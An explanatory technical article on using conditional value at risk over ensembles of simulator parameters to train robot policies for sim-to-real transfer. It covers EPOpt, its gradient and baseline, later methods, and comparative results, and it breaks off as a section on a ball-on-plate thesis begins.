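# CVaR over ensembles of simulator parameters for sim-to-real transfer of robot policies

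## Why train a robot on the worst of many simulators?

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome over a chosen worst fraction of cases. Roboticists use it to train controllers in simulation when they know a robot's physics only approximately. They run one controller in many simulators that differ in quantities such as mass and friction, and improve it on the simulators where it does worst. A controller that copes with those should have a better chance of working on the real robot.

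### Policies, returns and simulators

A policy is the rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does. It is usually a neural network that takes in joint positions and velocities and outputs motor commands. The policy improves through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The robot attempts the task, and a reward function scores each moment of the attempt, which is called an episode. A common test problem is the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must hop forward as fast as possible. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) rewarded the hopper at every step for forward speed, added a bonus of 1 for staying up, and subtracted a small penalty for large motor torques. The return is the total reward of one episode. Researchers often discount it, multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t with γ a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less.

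A physics simulator computes how the robot and its surroundings move. At each small time step, it applies the motor command and solves the equations of motion from the current positions and velocities. The equations contain parameters that somebody has to set, such as masses, friction coefficients, joint damping and the delay between a command and the motor's response. Together, these simulator parameters are written p, and J(π, p) is the expected return of policy π in the simulator with parameters p.

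Training on a real robot is slow and wears out the machine, and a half-trained policy can damage the robot or injure a bystander. Simulators avoid these problems, and current ones run thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025, *The Reality Gap in Robotics*). Zero-shot transfer means running the finished policy on the real robot without further training there.

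The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and how it performs on the robot. Part of the gap comes from wrong parameter values, such as friction, which is hard to measure and drifts as parts wear. Part of it comes from missing physics. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of the battery, which simulators rarely include. Its voltage drops under load and with age, so the motors deliver less torque than the simulator assumes. An unmodelled effect is a physical effect that none of the simulators used in training varies or represents correctly. An engineer can cover a wrong friction coefficient by trying several values, but none of those values will make the simulator model the battery.

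### Why a policy tuned to one simulator fails

A learning algorithm keeps changes to the policy that raise the simulated return. Some of these changes would also help the real robot, but others raise the return only by exploiting errors in the simulator. The algorithm measures only simulated return, so it can't separate the two kinds, and both accumulate as training continues.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters, in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, put this effect into a formula and named it the simulation optimization bias. Suppose that an engineer draws n settings of the parameters at random and writes Ĵ_n(π) for the average of J(π, p) over those n settings. The bias is

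E[ max over π of Ĵ_n(π) ] − max over π of E[ J(π, p) ] ≥ 0.

The first term is the simulated score of the policy that does best on the sample, and the second is the best score that any policy can reach over all possible settings. The difference between them, the bias, is never negative, because the search picks its policy after seeing the sample, so the policy's score benefits from chance features of that sample. This holds even when the errors in the parameters are unbiased. The bias shrinks on average as n grows, which is a first reason to use many simulators instead of one (n = 1). The result assumes that the real robot's parameters come from the same distribution as the sampled ones, so it does not cover unmodelled effects.

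Simulators often underestimate friction, which is difficult to model, so a policy trained in one may send commands too weak to move a physical robot at all. In other cases, a wrong parameter makes the motion unstable, which is dangerous for the robot and people nearby. Rajeswaran and colleagues showed that even a small error can make a policy fail, though they tested this only between simulators. They trained three hopper policies with a standard algorithm, on torso masses of 3, 6 and 9, and tested each over a range of masses. None worked over the whole range, and the hopper fell over at masses only slightly different from the one it had trained on.

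### Domain randomization and belief about one robot

Domain randomization is the usual remedy. The engineer chooses a probability distribution P over the simulator parameters, the parameter distribution, and the training program draws a fresh p from it at the start of each episode. One policy has to serve for all the draws, and it does not receive p as an input. The usual objective is the best average:

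maximise over π: E[ J(π, p) ], with p drawn from P.

These simulators form an ensemble, and the set of parameter values that P can produce is the support of P. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) calls domain randomization the dominant way to mitigate the sim-to-real gap and says its aim is for the real world to fall within the training support.

Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) remark in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* that drawing the parameters once per episode is the most common choice, but that nobody has given it a rigorous theoretical justification. Their practical argument for it uses a stack of cubes. If the program changes the cubes' sizes at every time step, the cubes lose contact or overlap, and the program has to move them to keep the stack together, which creates motion unrelated to the task. Drawing once per episode is also realistic for a quantity such as torso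 mass, which stays constant as a robot walks.

It is easy to misread what the distribution is about. A particular robot on a particular bench has one torso mass and one coefficient of friction in each joint, and there is nothing random about them. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) writes the real robot as a single fixed and unknown parameter vector, with P as a prior distribution over its value. Rajeswaran and colleagues likewise describe P as capturing a "subjective belief" about the target. On this reading the width of P measures ignorance: narrow for a mass that the engineer has put on a scale, wide for a friction coefficient that she has guessed. (A manufacturer who trains one policy for a thousand slightly different robots could read P as the actual spread among them, and then the average return would be a real average over the fleet. With one robot there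 is no fleet to average over.)

Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing a fixed fact, such as the friction in a particular robot's knee joint, and measurements reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation that remains when all the parameters are known, such as the noise in a joint sensor, which differs from one reading to the next.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles*, study an ensemble whose spread is purely epistemic. They fit a simulator to recorded episodes, then fit it again to random resamples of the same recordings, and treat each fit as one member. The members disagree when there are few recordings, but this disagreement vanishes as recordings accumulate, whereas sensor noise would remain. They also point out that a single fitted simulator gives no measure of the uncertainty in its own estimate.

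In theory, the definition of J(π, p) separates aleatoric uncertainty from ignorance of the physics. J(π, p) averages over everything that varies within a simulator whose parameters p are known, so any spread that remains when p is drawn from P reflects ignorance of the physics. R denotes J(π, p) for a given policy π with p drawn from P, an expected return that is random only because p is.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

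The value at risk (VaR) of the return R at level ε is the return below which the worst fraction ε of cases falls. With ε = 0.1, it is the threshold for the worst tenth of the simulators. VaR does not depend on how far returns fall below this threshold, so a return of zero counts the same as one just under the VaR. CVaR at level ε is the average return over the worst fraction ε of cases, so it does depend on how low those returns are. At ε = 1, CVaR equals the mean, the objective of ordinary domain randomization, and as ε approaches 0, it approaches the worst-case return.

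Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula for CVaR that makes it practical to optimise. In terms of returns it reads

CVaR_ε(R) = max over y of { y − E[(y − R)+]/ε },

where (x)+ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. They worked with financial losses at a level β and a minimum in place of the maximum; putting R for minus the loss and ε for 1 − β gives the version here, so their customary β = 0.95 corresponds to ε = 0.05.

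This works because each unit increase in y adds 1 through the first term and subtracts P(R < y)/ε through the second. The expression therefore rises until a fraction ε of the cases lie below y, then falls. Its maximum is at the VaR, where it equals the average return of the cases in the tail.

A program can adjust the policy and y together, without finding the VaR first. VaR calculated from a finite set of scenarios can have many local optima, which makes it hard to optimize, whereas the expression in braces has a single peak or plateau in y. For a portfolio whose losses are convex in its holdings, Rockafellar and Uryasev show that the joint problem is also convex, so any local optimum is global. This guarantee does not carry over to robot policies, because a neural network's return is not a concave function of its weights.

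### Two policies and ten friction values

Suppose an engineer considers ten friction values equally likely for her robot and has two policies to choose from. Policy A, a fast gait, has a return of 100 on eight of the values but slips on the other two, where its returns are 40 and 20. Policy B, a slower gait, has a return of 80 on the same eight values and returns of 75 and 70 on the other two.

| Objective | Policy A | Policy B | Preferred |
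|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (ε = 1) | 86 | 78.5 | A |
| CVaR at ε = 0.2 | 30 | 72.5 | B |
| Worst case | 20 | 70 | B |

At ε = 0.2 the tail is the two worst values out of ten, so CVaR is (40 + 20)/2 = 30 for A and (75 + 70)/2 = 72.5 for B. The formula gives the same results. For A with y = 100, two of the ten values have shortfalls, of 60 and 80, so the mean shortfall over all ten is 14, and 100 − 14/0.2 = 30. With y = 40, the only shortfall is 20, so the mean is 2, and 40 − 2/0.2 = 30. Every y between 40 and 100 gives the same answer because A has no results between those two numbers.

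These plateaus occur because the list of cases is finite. The 1999 paper assumed continuous distributions to avoid technical trouble, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* later extended the theory to discrete ones. With a discrete distribution, the tail may have to include part of a case. At ε = 0.25, the tail contains two and a half of the ten friction values, and A scores (20 + 40 + half of 100)/2.5 = 44.

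B is the better choice only when ε is below 0.625. For ε of 0.2 or more, A's CVaR is 100 − 14/ε and B's is 80 − 1.5/ε. The two are equal at ε = 0.625, and A's is higher above that level.

Rajeswaran and colleagues argue for optimizing the tail because a policy with the best average can still perform very unevenly across the ensemble. Policy A averages 86 but doesn't return close to that at any friction value. Policy B returns 20 points less than A at eight of the ten values and 35 and 50 points more at the other two, so its average is 7.5 points lower. An engineer who trusts her ten probabilities, and whose returns measure everything she cares about, has no reason to accept that loss. She would need a further reason to choose B, for instance that a fall breaks the robot and the reward function doesn't account for the repair, or that her probabilities are guesses and the slippery values may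 be more likely than she supposed.

Optimizing the worst case requires only the support of the parameter distribution, not the probabilities, but the result depends entirely on the most extreme simulator. If we add an eleventh, equally likely friction value so low that every policy returns 0 on it, the worst case becomes 0 for both A and B, and the objective cannot distinguish them. CVaR at ε = 0.2 still can, at about 12.7 for A and 38.6 for B. Muratore and colleagues warn of the same problem when training against an unrestricted adversary, which can always produce conditions in which the policy cannot succeed and so learns nothing. CVaR reduces the problem by averaging over a tail of fixed probability, but it depends on P because P determines which simulators make up the worst fifth.

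### Where the idea came from

The focus on bad cases comes from robust control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers for the worst model in a given set, typically without assigning probabilities to the models and mostly for linear systems or small discrete ones. The risk measure, CVaR, came from finance, although Rockafellar and Uryasev had noted that their technique would apply elsewhere. Meanwhile, roboticists had begun to use several models at once. In 2010, Wang and colleagues randomized the simulator for walking controllers and optimized average performance, and in 2015, Mordatch and colleagues planned the motions of a small humanoid with Ensemble-CIO, which used a small, finite set of models. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) distinguishes such earlier methods from domain randomization by how often they sample,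 which is once at the start rather than at every episode. In 2016, EPOpt combined these ideas by training neural network policies on the worst fraction of a freshly drawn ensemble.

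## How does EPOpt train on the worst tail?

EPOpt (Ensemble Policy Optimization) improves a policy in small steps. At each step, it runs the policy in a few hundred simulators with newly sampled parameters, then adjusts the policy using only the episodes that went badly.

### The objective

Rajeswaran and colleagues describe their objective as a softer version of the worst-case objective in robust control. Written with J and P, it reads

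maximise over π and y: ∫ J(π, p) P(p) dp, over all p with J(π, p) ≤ y,

subject to: Prob[ J(π, p) ≤ y ] = ε.

The constraint forces y to equal the VaR, so the integral covers exactly the worst fraction ε of the simulators. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, y is free and the maximisation finds the VaR.

The integral adds up the probability-weighted returns in the tail without dividing by ε, so it equals ε times the CVaR. For the fast gait (policy A) and the slow gait (policy B), the integrals at ε = 0.2 are 6 and 14.5, one fifth of the CVaRs of 30 and 72.5. Leaving out the factor 1/ε does not change which policy is best, since ε is the same for every policy being compared. It would matter only when comparing scores at different values of ε.

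### One iteration, step by step

The engineer supplies the parameter distribution P, an untrained policy, the batch size N and the level ε. Each iteration then has five steps:

1. Draw N parameter settings from P.
2. Run the current policy for one episode in each of the N simulators, recording the states, actions and rewards.
3. Add up the discounted rewards of each episode, and find Q, the return at the ε-percentile of the N returns.
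4. Keep the episodes with returns at or below Q, and discard the rest.
5. Change the policy by one policy-gradient step, calculated from the kept episodes alone.

Q is an estimate of the VaR. Step 3 ranks single episodes, whereas the objective ranks simulators by their expected return, so an unlucky episode in an easy simulator can also end up in the tail. The next iteration starts with N new simulators. EPOpt can revise P with data from the robot in a separate procedure.

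Rajeswaran and colleagues write that their method more often samples the models on which the policy does poorly. In their listed algorithm, however, step 1 always samples from P, and difficult simulators gain influence only because step 4 removes the easy ones. This affects how much computation is needed, since the program still has to simulate every episode it discards.

Step 5 can use any policy-gradient method that works on batches of episodes. Rajeswaran and colleagues chose trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far one update can shift the probabilities of the policy's actions. They also tried REINFORCE, an older method that follows the plain gradient, and it did much worse on the hopper. That comparison used ε = 1, which keeps every episode.

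The policy is a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units that outputs an average torque for each motor. During training, the program adds random noise to these torques. Policy-gradient methods require this randomness because they work by making some of the actions the policy tried more probable and others less probable.

### The gradient of CVaR

Let G be the return of a single episode, and let S be the sum over the episode of ∇ log π(a_t | s_t), where a_t is the action at time t, s_t is the state, and the gradient is with respect to the network's weights. Moving the weights in the direction S makes the actions of that episode more probable. The ordinary policy gradient, for the average return, is

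∇ E[G] = E[ (G − b) S ].

The baseline b does not change the expected value of the estimate, because S averages to zero, but a good choice of b makes the estimate much less noisy. If b is the average return, episodes with above-average returns become more probable and the others become less probable.

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the corresponding formula for the tail:

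∇ CVaR_ε(G) = E[ (G − VaR_ε) S | G ≤ VaR_ε ].

The gradient estimate from a batch is the sum of (G − Q) S over the kept episodes, divided by εN. The simulator's physics does not appear in this formula because the policy's weights don't affect friction or mass, so the method works with non-differentiable simulators. The estimate is slightly biased because Q is itself an estimate of the VaR, but the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N.

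In this formula the baseline has to be the VaR. To see why, let f(x) be the probability density of the return and v the VaR. Then ε · CVaR is the integral of x f(x) up to v. A small change in a weight of the network changes f, and it also moves v. Using a prime for the derivative with respect to that weight, the change in the integral is

∫ x f′(x) dx + v f(v) v′.

The tail must keep probability ε, so ∫ f′(x) dx + f(v) v′ = 0. Solving for f(v) v′ and substituting gives ∫ (x − v) f′(x) dx. Subtracting the VaR, v, as a baseline thus accounts for the episodes that enter or leave the tail as the policy changes.

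Without a baseline, training on the worst episodes can make the policy worse. Suppose policy A runs once on each of its ten friction values and the program keeps the two worst episodes, with returns of 20 and 40. The baseline Q is 40, so the correct factors G − Q are −20 and 0, and the update makes the actions in the worst episode less likely. Without the baseline, the factors are +20 and +40, so the update makes the actions in both episodes more likely, even though the robot slipped in both.

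Tamar and colleagues give an example in which the error has no limit. Suppose that returns follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1, and that ε = 0.5. Raising μ by one unit raises the CVaR by one unit, so the true gradient is 1. Without the baseline, the formula gives 1 − 0.80μ, which has the wrong sign when μ is above 1.25. (Their appendix has a plus sign here and puts the reversal at μ below −1.25, but working out the expectation gives the minus sign.)

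### The baseline in EPOpt

EPOpt subtracts a baseline instead of Q. The baseline predicts the return still to come at each time step, using a linear function of features that change during the episode. Rajeswaran and colleagues fit this function only to the kept episodes, so it is roughly the average for the tail. If the baseline were a single average of 30, the two bad episodes of policy A would have factors of −10 and +10, and the update would favour the better one.

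They tested how much the baseline matters on the hopper. After 100 iterations at ε = 1 with the baseline, they switched to ε = 0.1 and trained for another 100 iterations, with or without it. Without it, the average return fell very quickly. They saw the same fall when they left the baseline out of the first 100 iterations too. They compared their baseline only with having none, so the experiment does not show whether subtracting the VaR would have done better.

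In theory, a baseline other than the VaR biases the gradient. In *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023) name EPOpt as a method that accepts this bias to reduce noise. They also prove that the bias disappears in a related problem, where the program ranks tasks by expected return and trains on the worst fraction of them. The policy does not affect each task's probability, so changing the policy cannot make the tasks in the tail more or less likely. Tasks at the edge of the tail may still swap places, but their expected returns are equal when they do, so for small policy changes the swap does not affect the average. In this problem, any baseline that does not depend on the policy's weights therefore leaves the gradient unbiased.

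EPOpt's objective has the same form, with simulators in place of tasks, so the argument should apply to it too. It does not fully apply to the algorithm, because the algorithm ranks single episodes and the policy affects how probable each episode is. To remove the bias, EPOpt would have to run several episodes in each simulator and rank the simulators by their average returns.

### Why training starts at ε = 1

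Rajeswaran and colleagues found that learning was unstable when they used a small ε from the start. An untrained hopper falls over in nearly every simulator. The few episodes in which it hops a few times are the ones worth imitating, but step 4 discards them because their returns are above Q. The remaining episodes consist mostly of actions to avoid, and avoiding those actions is not enough to produce a hop.

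To address this, EPOpt uses ε = 1 for the first iterations, so that good episodes count too, and then switches to the smaller value. In the paper's comparison of ε values, each policy trained for 100 iterations at ε = 1 and another 100 at its final value.

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, named the problem "blindness to success" and analysed an extreme case of it. Suppose that a fraction β of all episodes share the same lowest return, and that β is larger than ε. Every kept episode then usually has a return of exactly Q, so all the factors G − Q are zero and the policy does not change. They show that the probability of escaping within n iterations is at most

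n · exp(−2N(β − ε)²).

With N = 400, ε = 0.05 and β = 0.25, the chance of escaping within a million iterations is below one in ten million.

They demonstrated this in a maze with a short route and a long one. The agent loses a point per step, up to 32, and gains 16 for reaching the target. In a fifth of the episodes, there is a guard on the short route, and passing the guard loses the agent another 32 points on average. The short route has the higher average return, but the long route has the better CVaR. When trained with the gradient of Tamar and colleagues at ε = 0.05, the agent took the long route in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of these was ever among the worst 5 per cent. In most iterations, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target in any of the worst 5 per cent of episodes, so they all had a return of −32 and the gradient was zero.

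Starting with the average objective, as EPOpt does, did not solve the problem in the maze, because the agent learned the short route and stayed with it. The hopper is probably easier, since small adjustments can turn a fast gait into a more careful one, whereas there is no useful compromise between the maze's two routes. The 100 iterations at ε = 1 are therefore a rule of thumb that worked on the tasks Rajeswaran and colleagues tried. On a robot with two very different ways of doing a task, they could leave the policy stuck with the riskier one.

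### What the discarded episodes cost

Rajeswaran and colleagues drew 240 simulators per iteration and ran one episode of up to 1,000 time steps in each, spread over six processors. At ε = 0.1, the update uses 24 of these episodes, and the other 216 are used only to find Q. At ε = 0.05, the update uses only 12.

A full run of 200 iterations takes 48,000 episodes. EPOpt uses every episode in the first 100 iterations but discards 21,600 in the second 100, or 45 per cent of the run's total. The share of time steps used is probably lower than the share of episodes used, because an episode ends when the hopper falls, and the worst episodes tend to be those with early falls.

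Fewer episodes also make the gradient noisier. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* estimates that the variance grows by a factor of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, training would need about 2,400 episodes per iteration to leave 240 for the update.

### Later methods that use more of the data

One way to avoid discarding episodes is to keep the average as the objective and turn the CVaR into a constraint. Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization*, did this for policies made up of options. An option is a sub-policy with its own rule for when to stop, such as one for walking on slippery ground and another for jumping onto a box. In terms of returns, their problem is to maximise E[G] while keeping CVaR_ε(G) at or above a chosen minimum. They replace the return of each episode with

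G − (λ/ε)(y − G)+,

where y estimates the VaR and λ is a penalty weight. The program raises λ while the CVaR is below the minimum and lowers it otherwise. With λ = 1, ε = 0.2 and y = 40, an episode with a return of 100 still counts as 100, but one with a return of 20 counts as −80. Every episode enters the update, and the bad ones weigh more.

Hiraoka and colleagues compared their method with a version of EPOpt for options at ε = 0.1, on three simulated robots with randomly drawn physics. Over 36 training runs per setting, their method had a higher average return and a better CVaR. They set the minimum CVaR to the best value any competing method reached, so they needed those results first. An engineer without them would have to guess, and a minimum that no policy can meet would make λ grow without bound. Their derivation also lets the physical parameters vary independently between states,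 unlike those of a robot with a fixed torso mass.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2021) worked on the instability instead. Their title, *Monotonic Robust Policy Optimization with Model Discrepancy*, indicates that they aimed for robust performance that improves steadily over training.

Another way to save data is importance sampling, which draws difficult simulators more often and weights the episodes to correct for it. Suppose slippery floors have a probability of 0.1 under P but make up half of the batch. Each slippery episode then gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and each of the others gets 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted average still estimates the average under P, but the batch contains five times as many slippery episodes. Tamar and colleagues had already tried importance sampling on Tetris, with ε = 0.01 and 200 games per iteration, which leaves two games for the update. It made training more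 than twice as fast.

Nobody knows in advance which simulators are hard, and the hard ones change as the policy learns. Greenberg and colleagues (2022) used the cross-entropy method to find them. After each batch, the program fits a new sampling distribution to the conditions in the worst episodes. If that distribution is normal over friction, for instance, the program calculates the weighted mean and variance of friction in those episodes. Most of the next batch comes from the new distribution, but a fifth still comes from the original one in case the hard conditions have changed.

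They combined this sampler with a gradual version of EPOpt's initial phase, in which ε falls steadily from 1 to its final value over the first 80 per cent of training. In the maze, the agent learned the long route only with both parts. It learned the short route when ε was lowered gradually without the sampler, and got stuck when the sampler was used without the gradual change. In a driving game at ε = 0.01, the combination cut the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of episodes by 28 per cent compared with the other methods. Neither the maze nor the driving game involved a robot with uncertain physics.

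Greenberg and colleagues did include such robots in their 2023 paper on meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to adapt to a new task from its experience in that task so far. In some experiments, each task was a simulated robot with a different mass, head size or damping. One of the two methods they tried, CVaR-ML, trains only on the tasks with the lowest returns, as EPOpt does. The other, RoML, uses the cross-entropy sampler to draw hard tasks more often, then trains on the whole batch without weights to undo the change in sampling. Both build on VariBAD, an existing algorithm that optimises the average return. The table gives the average return over the worst 5 per cent of 1,000 test tasks for the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner.

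| What varies between tasks | VariBAD | CVaR-ML | RoML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass | 1,072 | 38 | 1,259 |
| Mass, head size and damping | 835 | 76 | 935 |
| Ten random parameters, set a | 1,126 | 120 | 1,227 |
| Ten random parameters, set b | 1,536 | 141 | 1,697 |
| Ten random parameters, set c | 988 | 81 | 999 |

Selecting the tail failed completely, and longer training did not help. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the small number of tasks left in each update. This doesn't show that EPOpt would fail on the same robots, because CVaR-ML had no initial phase at ε = 1 and its policies had to learn to adapt, which is harder. RoML improved the CVaR in all 18 of their experiments, though some of the gains, like the one for set c, are within the variation between training runs. It also raised the average return in five of the 18.

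The sampler can only use distributions from the family the engineer specifies. A robot might fall both on very slippery floors and on floors with so much friction that its foot catches. A distribution with a single peak could concentrate on only one of these conditions.

Simulators that run thousands of robots in parallel make the discarded episodes less of a problem. A batch of 4,000 episodes at ε = 0.1 leaves 400 for the update, more than the entire batch that Rajeswaran and colleagues used. Training still needs a careful start, however. In the bound on escaping blindness to success, the batch size N appears in the negative exponent, so a larger batch makes escape less likely. If all the episodes in the tail have the same return, the gradient is zero regardless of batch size.

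## How much does the tail objective gain in simulation?

In the original EPOpt tests, training a simulated hopper on an ensemble nearly doubled its average return. Concentrating on the worst tenth of the episodes then made falls much rarer but lowered that average by about 5 per cent. Other researchers have since found gains on some tasks, none on others, and a few complete failures.

### The hopper and half-cheetah tests

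Rajeswaran and colleagues used the MuJoCo physics simulator and varied four parameters of each robot, including armature, which is the inertia of the joints. They drew each parameter from a normal distribution with lower and upper limits.

| Parameter | Hopper: limits | Hopper: mean (s.d.) | Half-cheetah: limits | Half-cheetah: mean (s.d.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 3.0–9.0 | 6.0 (1.5) | 3.0–9.0 | 6.0 (1.5) |
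| Ground friction | 1.5–2.5 | 2.0 (0.25) | 0.3–0.7 | 0.5 (0.1) |
| Joint damping | 1.0–4.0 | 2.5 (1.0) | 0.5–2.5 | 1.5 (0.5) |
| Armature | 0.5–1.5 | 1.0 (0.25) | 0.05–0.2 | 0.125 (0.04) |

They compared three policies. The first was trained with TRPO on a single simulator with every parameter at its mean, the second on the ensemble at ε = 1, which is ordinary domain randomization, and the third on the ensemble at ε = 0.1. They then ran each hopper policy, without further training, over a range of torso masses and friction values, the two parameters with the largest effect. The ε = 0.1 policy did well over the widest range. At most settings, its 10th-percentile return was also close to its average, so its returns varied little with the starting conditions.

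On the half-cheetah, the policy trained with ε = 0.1 again did well across the range. Rajeswaran and colleagues published that result as a colour map, without the figures needed to work out what was given up for the gain.

### What the ensemble adds and what the tail adds

For the hopper, they trained policies at eight values of ε and tested them on a grid of parameter settings. The table gives the returns for six of these policies and for the policy trained on the single simulator.

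| Training | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single simulator | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 646 | 1,323 |
| Ensemble, ε = 1 | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 1,928 | 3,461 |
| Ensemble, ε = 0.5 | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 1,969 | 3,430 |
| Ensemble, ε = 0.3 | 3,121 | 1,461 | 1,635 | 3,251 | 3,395 |
| Ensemble, ε = 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,259 | 3,362 |
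| Ensemble, ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,223 | 3,286 |
| Ensemble, ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,841 | 2,939 |

Replacing the single simulator with the ensemble at ε = 1 raises the mean by 1,514 and the 10th percentile by 940. Lowering ε to 0.1 then reduces the mean by 161 and raises the 10th percentile by another 1,494. The ensemble therefore accounts for all of the improvement in the mean and about two fifths of that in the 10th percentile. Anyone who compared EPOpt only with the single simulator would attribute both improvements to the tail objective.

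According to Rajeswaran and colleagues, a return above 2,500 roughly means that the hopper moved forward for the whole episode without falling. By that measure, the policy trained on the single simulator fell in more than half of the test cases. The policy trained with ε = 1 fell in 25 to 50 per cent of them, and the policy trained with ε = 0.1 fell in 5 to 10 per cent.

This also explains why the 10th percentile jumps between ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. The share of episodes with a fall drops below a tenth, so the 10th percentile moves from an episode with a fall to one without. At the 5th percentile, the policies trained with ε = 0.1 and ε = 1 both still fall, and the first scores only 420 points higher. These percentiles are values at risk. EPOpt is meant to raise the CVaR, which the published figures do not include.

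Lowering ε does not always improve results, even in the bad cases. The policy trained with ε = 0.05 beats the one trained with ε = 0.1 only at the 5th percentile, by 44 points, and is worse at the 10th. Each of its updates used only 12 episodes, so noisy gradients may explain its weaker results as much as excessive caution does. At ε = 0.5, the 5th and 10th percentiles are lower than at ε = 1. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the figures do not show the variation between training runs.

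The size of the gain also depends on the grid, which is evenly spaced and so counts every setting equally, whereas training draws settings near the mean more often. Masses between 4.5 and 7.5 make up half of the range but about 72 per cent of the training draws. Settings within one standard deviation of the mean for both mass and friction make up a quarter of the grid but about half of the draws.

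If most falls happen at extreme settings, they would be rarer under the training distribution, and the tail objective would have fewer to prevent. Its shortfall on the better runs would hardly change. From the median to the 90th percentile, where falls don't affect the results, the policy from ε = 0.1 is 175 to 221 points behind, or 5 to 6 per cent. An engineer who trusts her parameter distribution should weight the test settings by it. If she doubts it, the even grid is a useful second check, though equal weights are also a guess.

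All of these tests used parameters that had varied in training. In a separate experiment, Rajeswaran and colleagues tested torso mass, which had not varied in training.

### A test on six tasks

In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) tested EPOpt on six simulated tasks, combining it with two standard algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and advantage actor-critic (A2C). PPO limits the size of each update, as TRPO does, and A2C normally updates the policy after every few time steps. For the hopper, they varied motor power, torso density and joint friction, and counted an episode as a success if the robot walked 20 metres.

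They drew parameters uniformly from a box and tested on new draws from the same box, so training and testing weighted the parameters the same way. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes, averaged over five runs, for policies without memory.

| Task | A2C | PPO | EPOpt with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| MountainCar (drive up a hill) | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.9 |
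| Acrobot (swing up a two-link arm) | 72.9 | 72.8 | 69.2 |
| Pendulum (hold a pendulum upright) | 99.9 | 31.8 | 77.3 |
| Half-cheetah | 92.0 | 95.0 | 99.3 |
| Hopper | 11.0 | 39.7 | 80.8 |
| Average | 76.6 | 70.6 | 85.2 |

EPOpt raised PPO's average by almost 15 points, and nearly all of that came from the pendulum and the hopper. Even with fixed physics, PPO never succeeded on the pendulum, while EPOpt with PPO always did, so most of the gain there must have come from something other than robustness to different parameters.

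One possible explanation is the amount of data behind each update. EPOpt collected 100 complete episodes per iteration, and a hopper episode can last 1,000 time steps, whereas PPO collected trajectories of 128 to 512 steps. Running EPOpt at ε = 1 throughout would have shown how much the larger batches contributed, but Packer and colleagues did not do this. The same problem affects the hopper's gain of 41 points, which is also uncertain because the runs varied widely. The standard deviation was 29 points with EPOpt and 17 without, so the standard error of the difference was about 15.

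On MountainCar, all three methods succeeded in about 84 per cent of episodes. This suggests that no policy can reach the goal at the remaining settings, perhaps because the car is too heavy for its engine. If so, the worst tenth consists mostly of these settings, and training on them can do little to raise the success rate.

Packer and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the plain algorithms generalise better than the specialised ones, because EPOpt performed poorly in its other combinations. With A2C, it succeeded in only 7.7 per cent of episodes, compared with 76.6 per cent for A2C alone. With PPO and recurrent networks, it succeeded in 15.4 per cent, compared with 41.0 per cent for PPO alone.

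They suggested that EPOpt needs continuous actions, such as torques, rather than a choice between a few fixed pushes. That cannot be the whole explanation, since EPOpt with A2C and a memoryless network scored zero on all three tasks with continuous actions. It scored zero on those tasks even with fixed physics, so varied parameters were not the cause either. It may have made too few updates, because A2C normally updates every 5 to 15 time steps, while EPOpt updates once per batch of 100 episodes.

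They tuned the learning rates and some other settings by searching 183 configurations per training environment, and repeated the search five times. But they fixed the batch at 100 episodes and always set ε to 0.1 after the first 100 iterations. The budget of 15,000 episodes therefore left 50 iterations for the tail objective, each using 10 episodes for its update. Rajeswaran and colleagues had used 100 iterations with 24 episodes each, nearly five times as much tail data.

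Packer and colleagues also tested policies in settings unlike those in training, and their combined score included policies trained on fixed physics. EPOpt raised PPO's score from 48.4 to 59.3, but A2C without EPOpt scored 63.7.

The half-cheetah results show how much the possible gain depends on the parameter ranges. With Packer and colleagues' ranges, PPO already succeeded in 95 per cent of episodes, leaving little to improve. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), domain randomization did badly on the half-cheetah with one choice of mass and friction ranges, even on its training settings. With a better choice, it was the most robust method. The paper attributes the failure partly to the average objective, which let the policy do well on some settings and badly on others, and names EPOpt's CVaR objective as a remedy.

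### A ball on a plate

In his master's thesis at the Technical University of Darmstadt, *Learning Robust Control Policies from Simulations with Perturbed Parameters*, Treede found that the tail objective made the policy worse. In his task, a simulated robot arm tilts a plate to bring a ball to the plate's centre and keep it there. He varied the ball's mass, radius, sliding friction, rolling friction and centre of mass.

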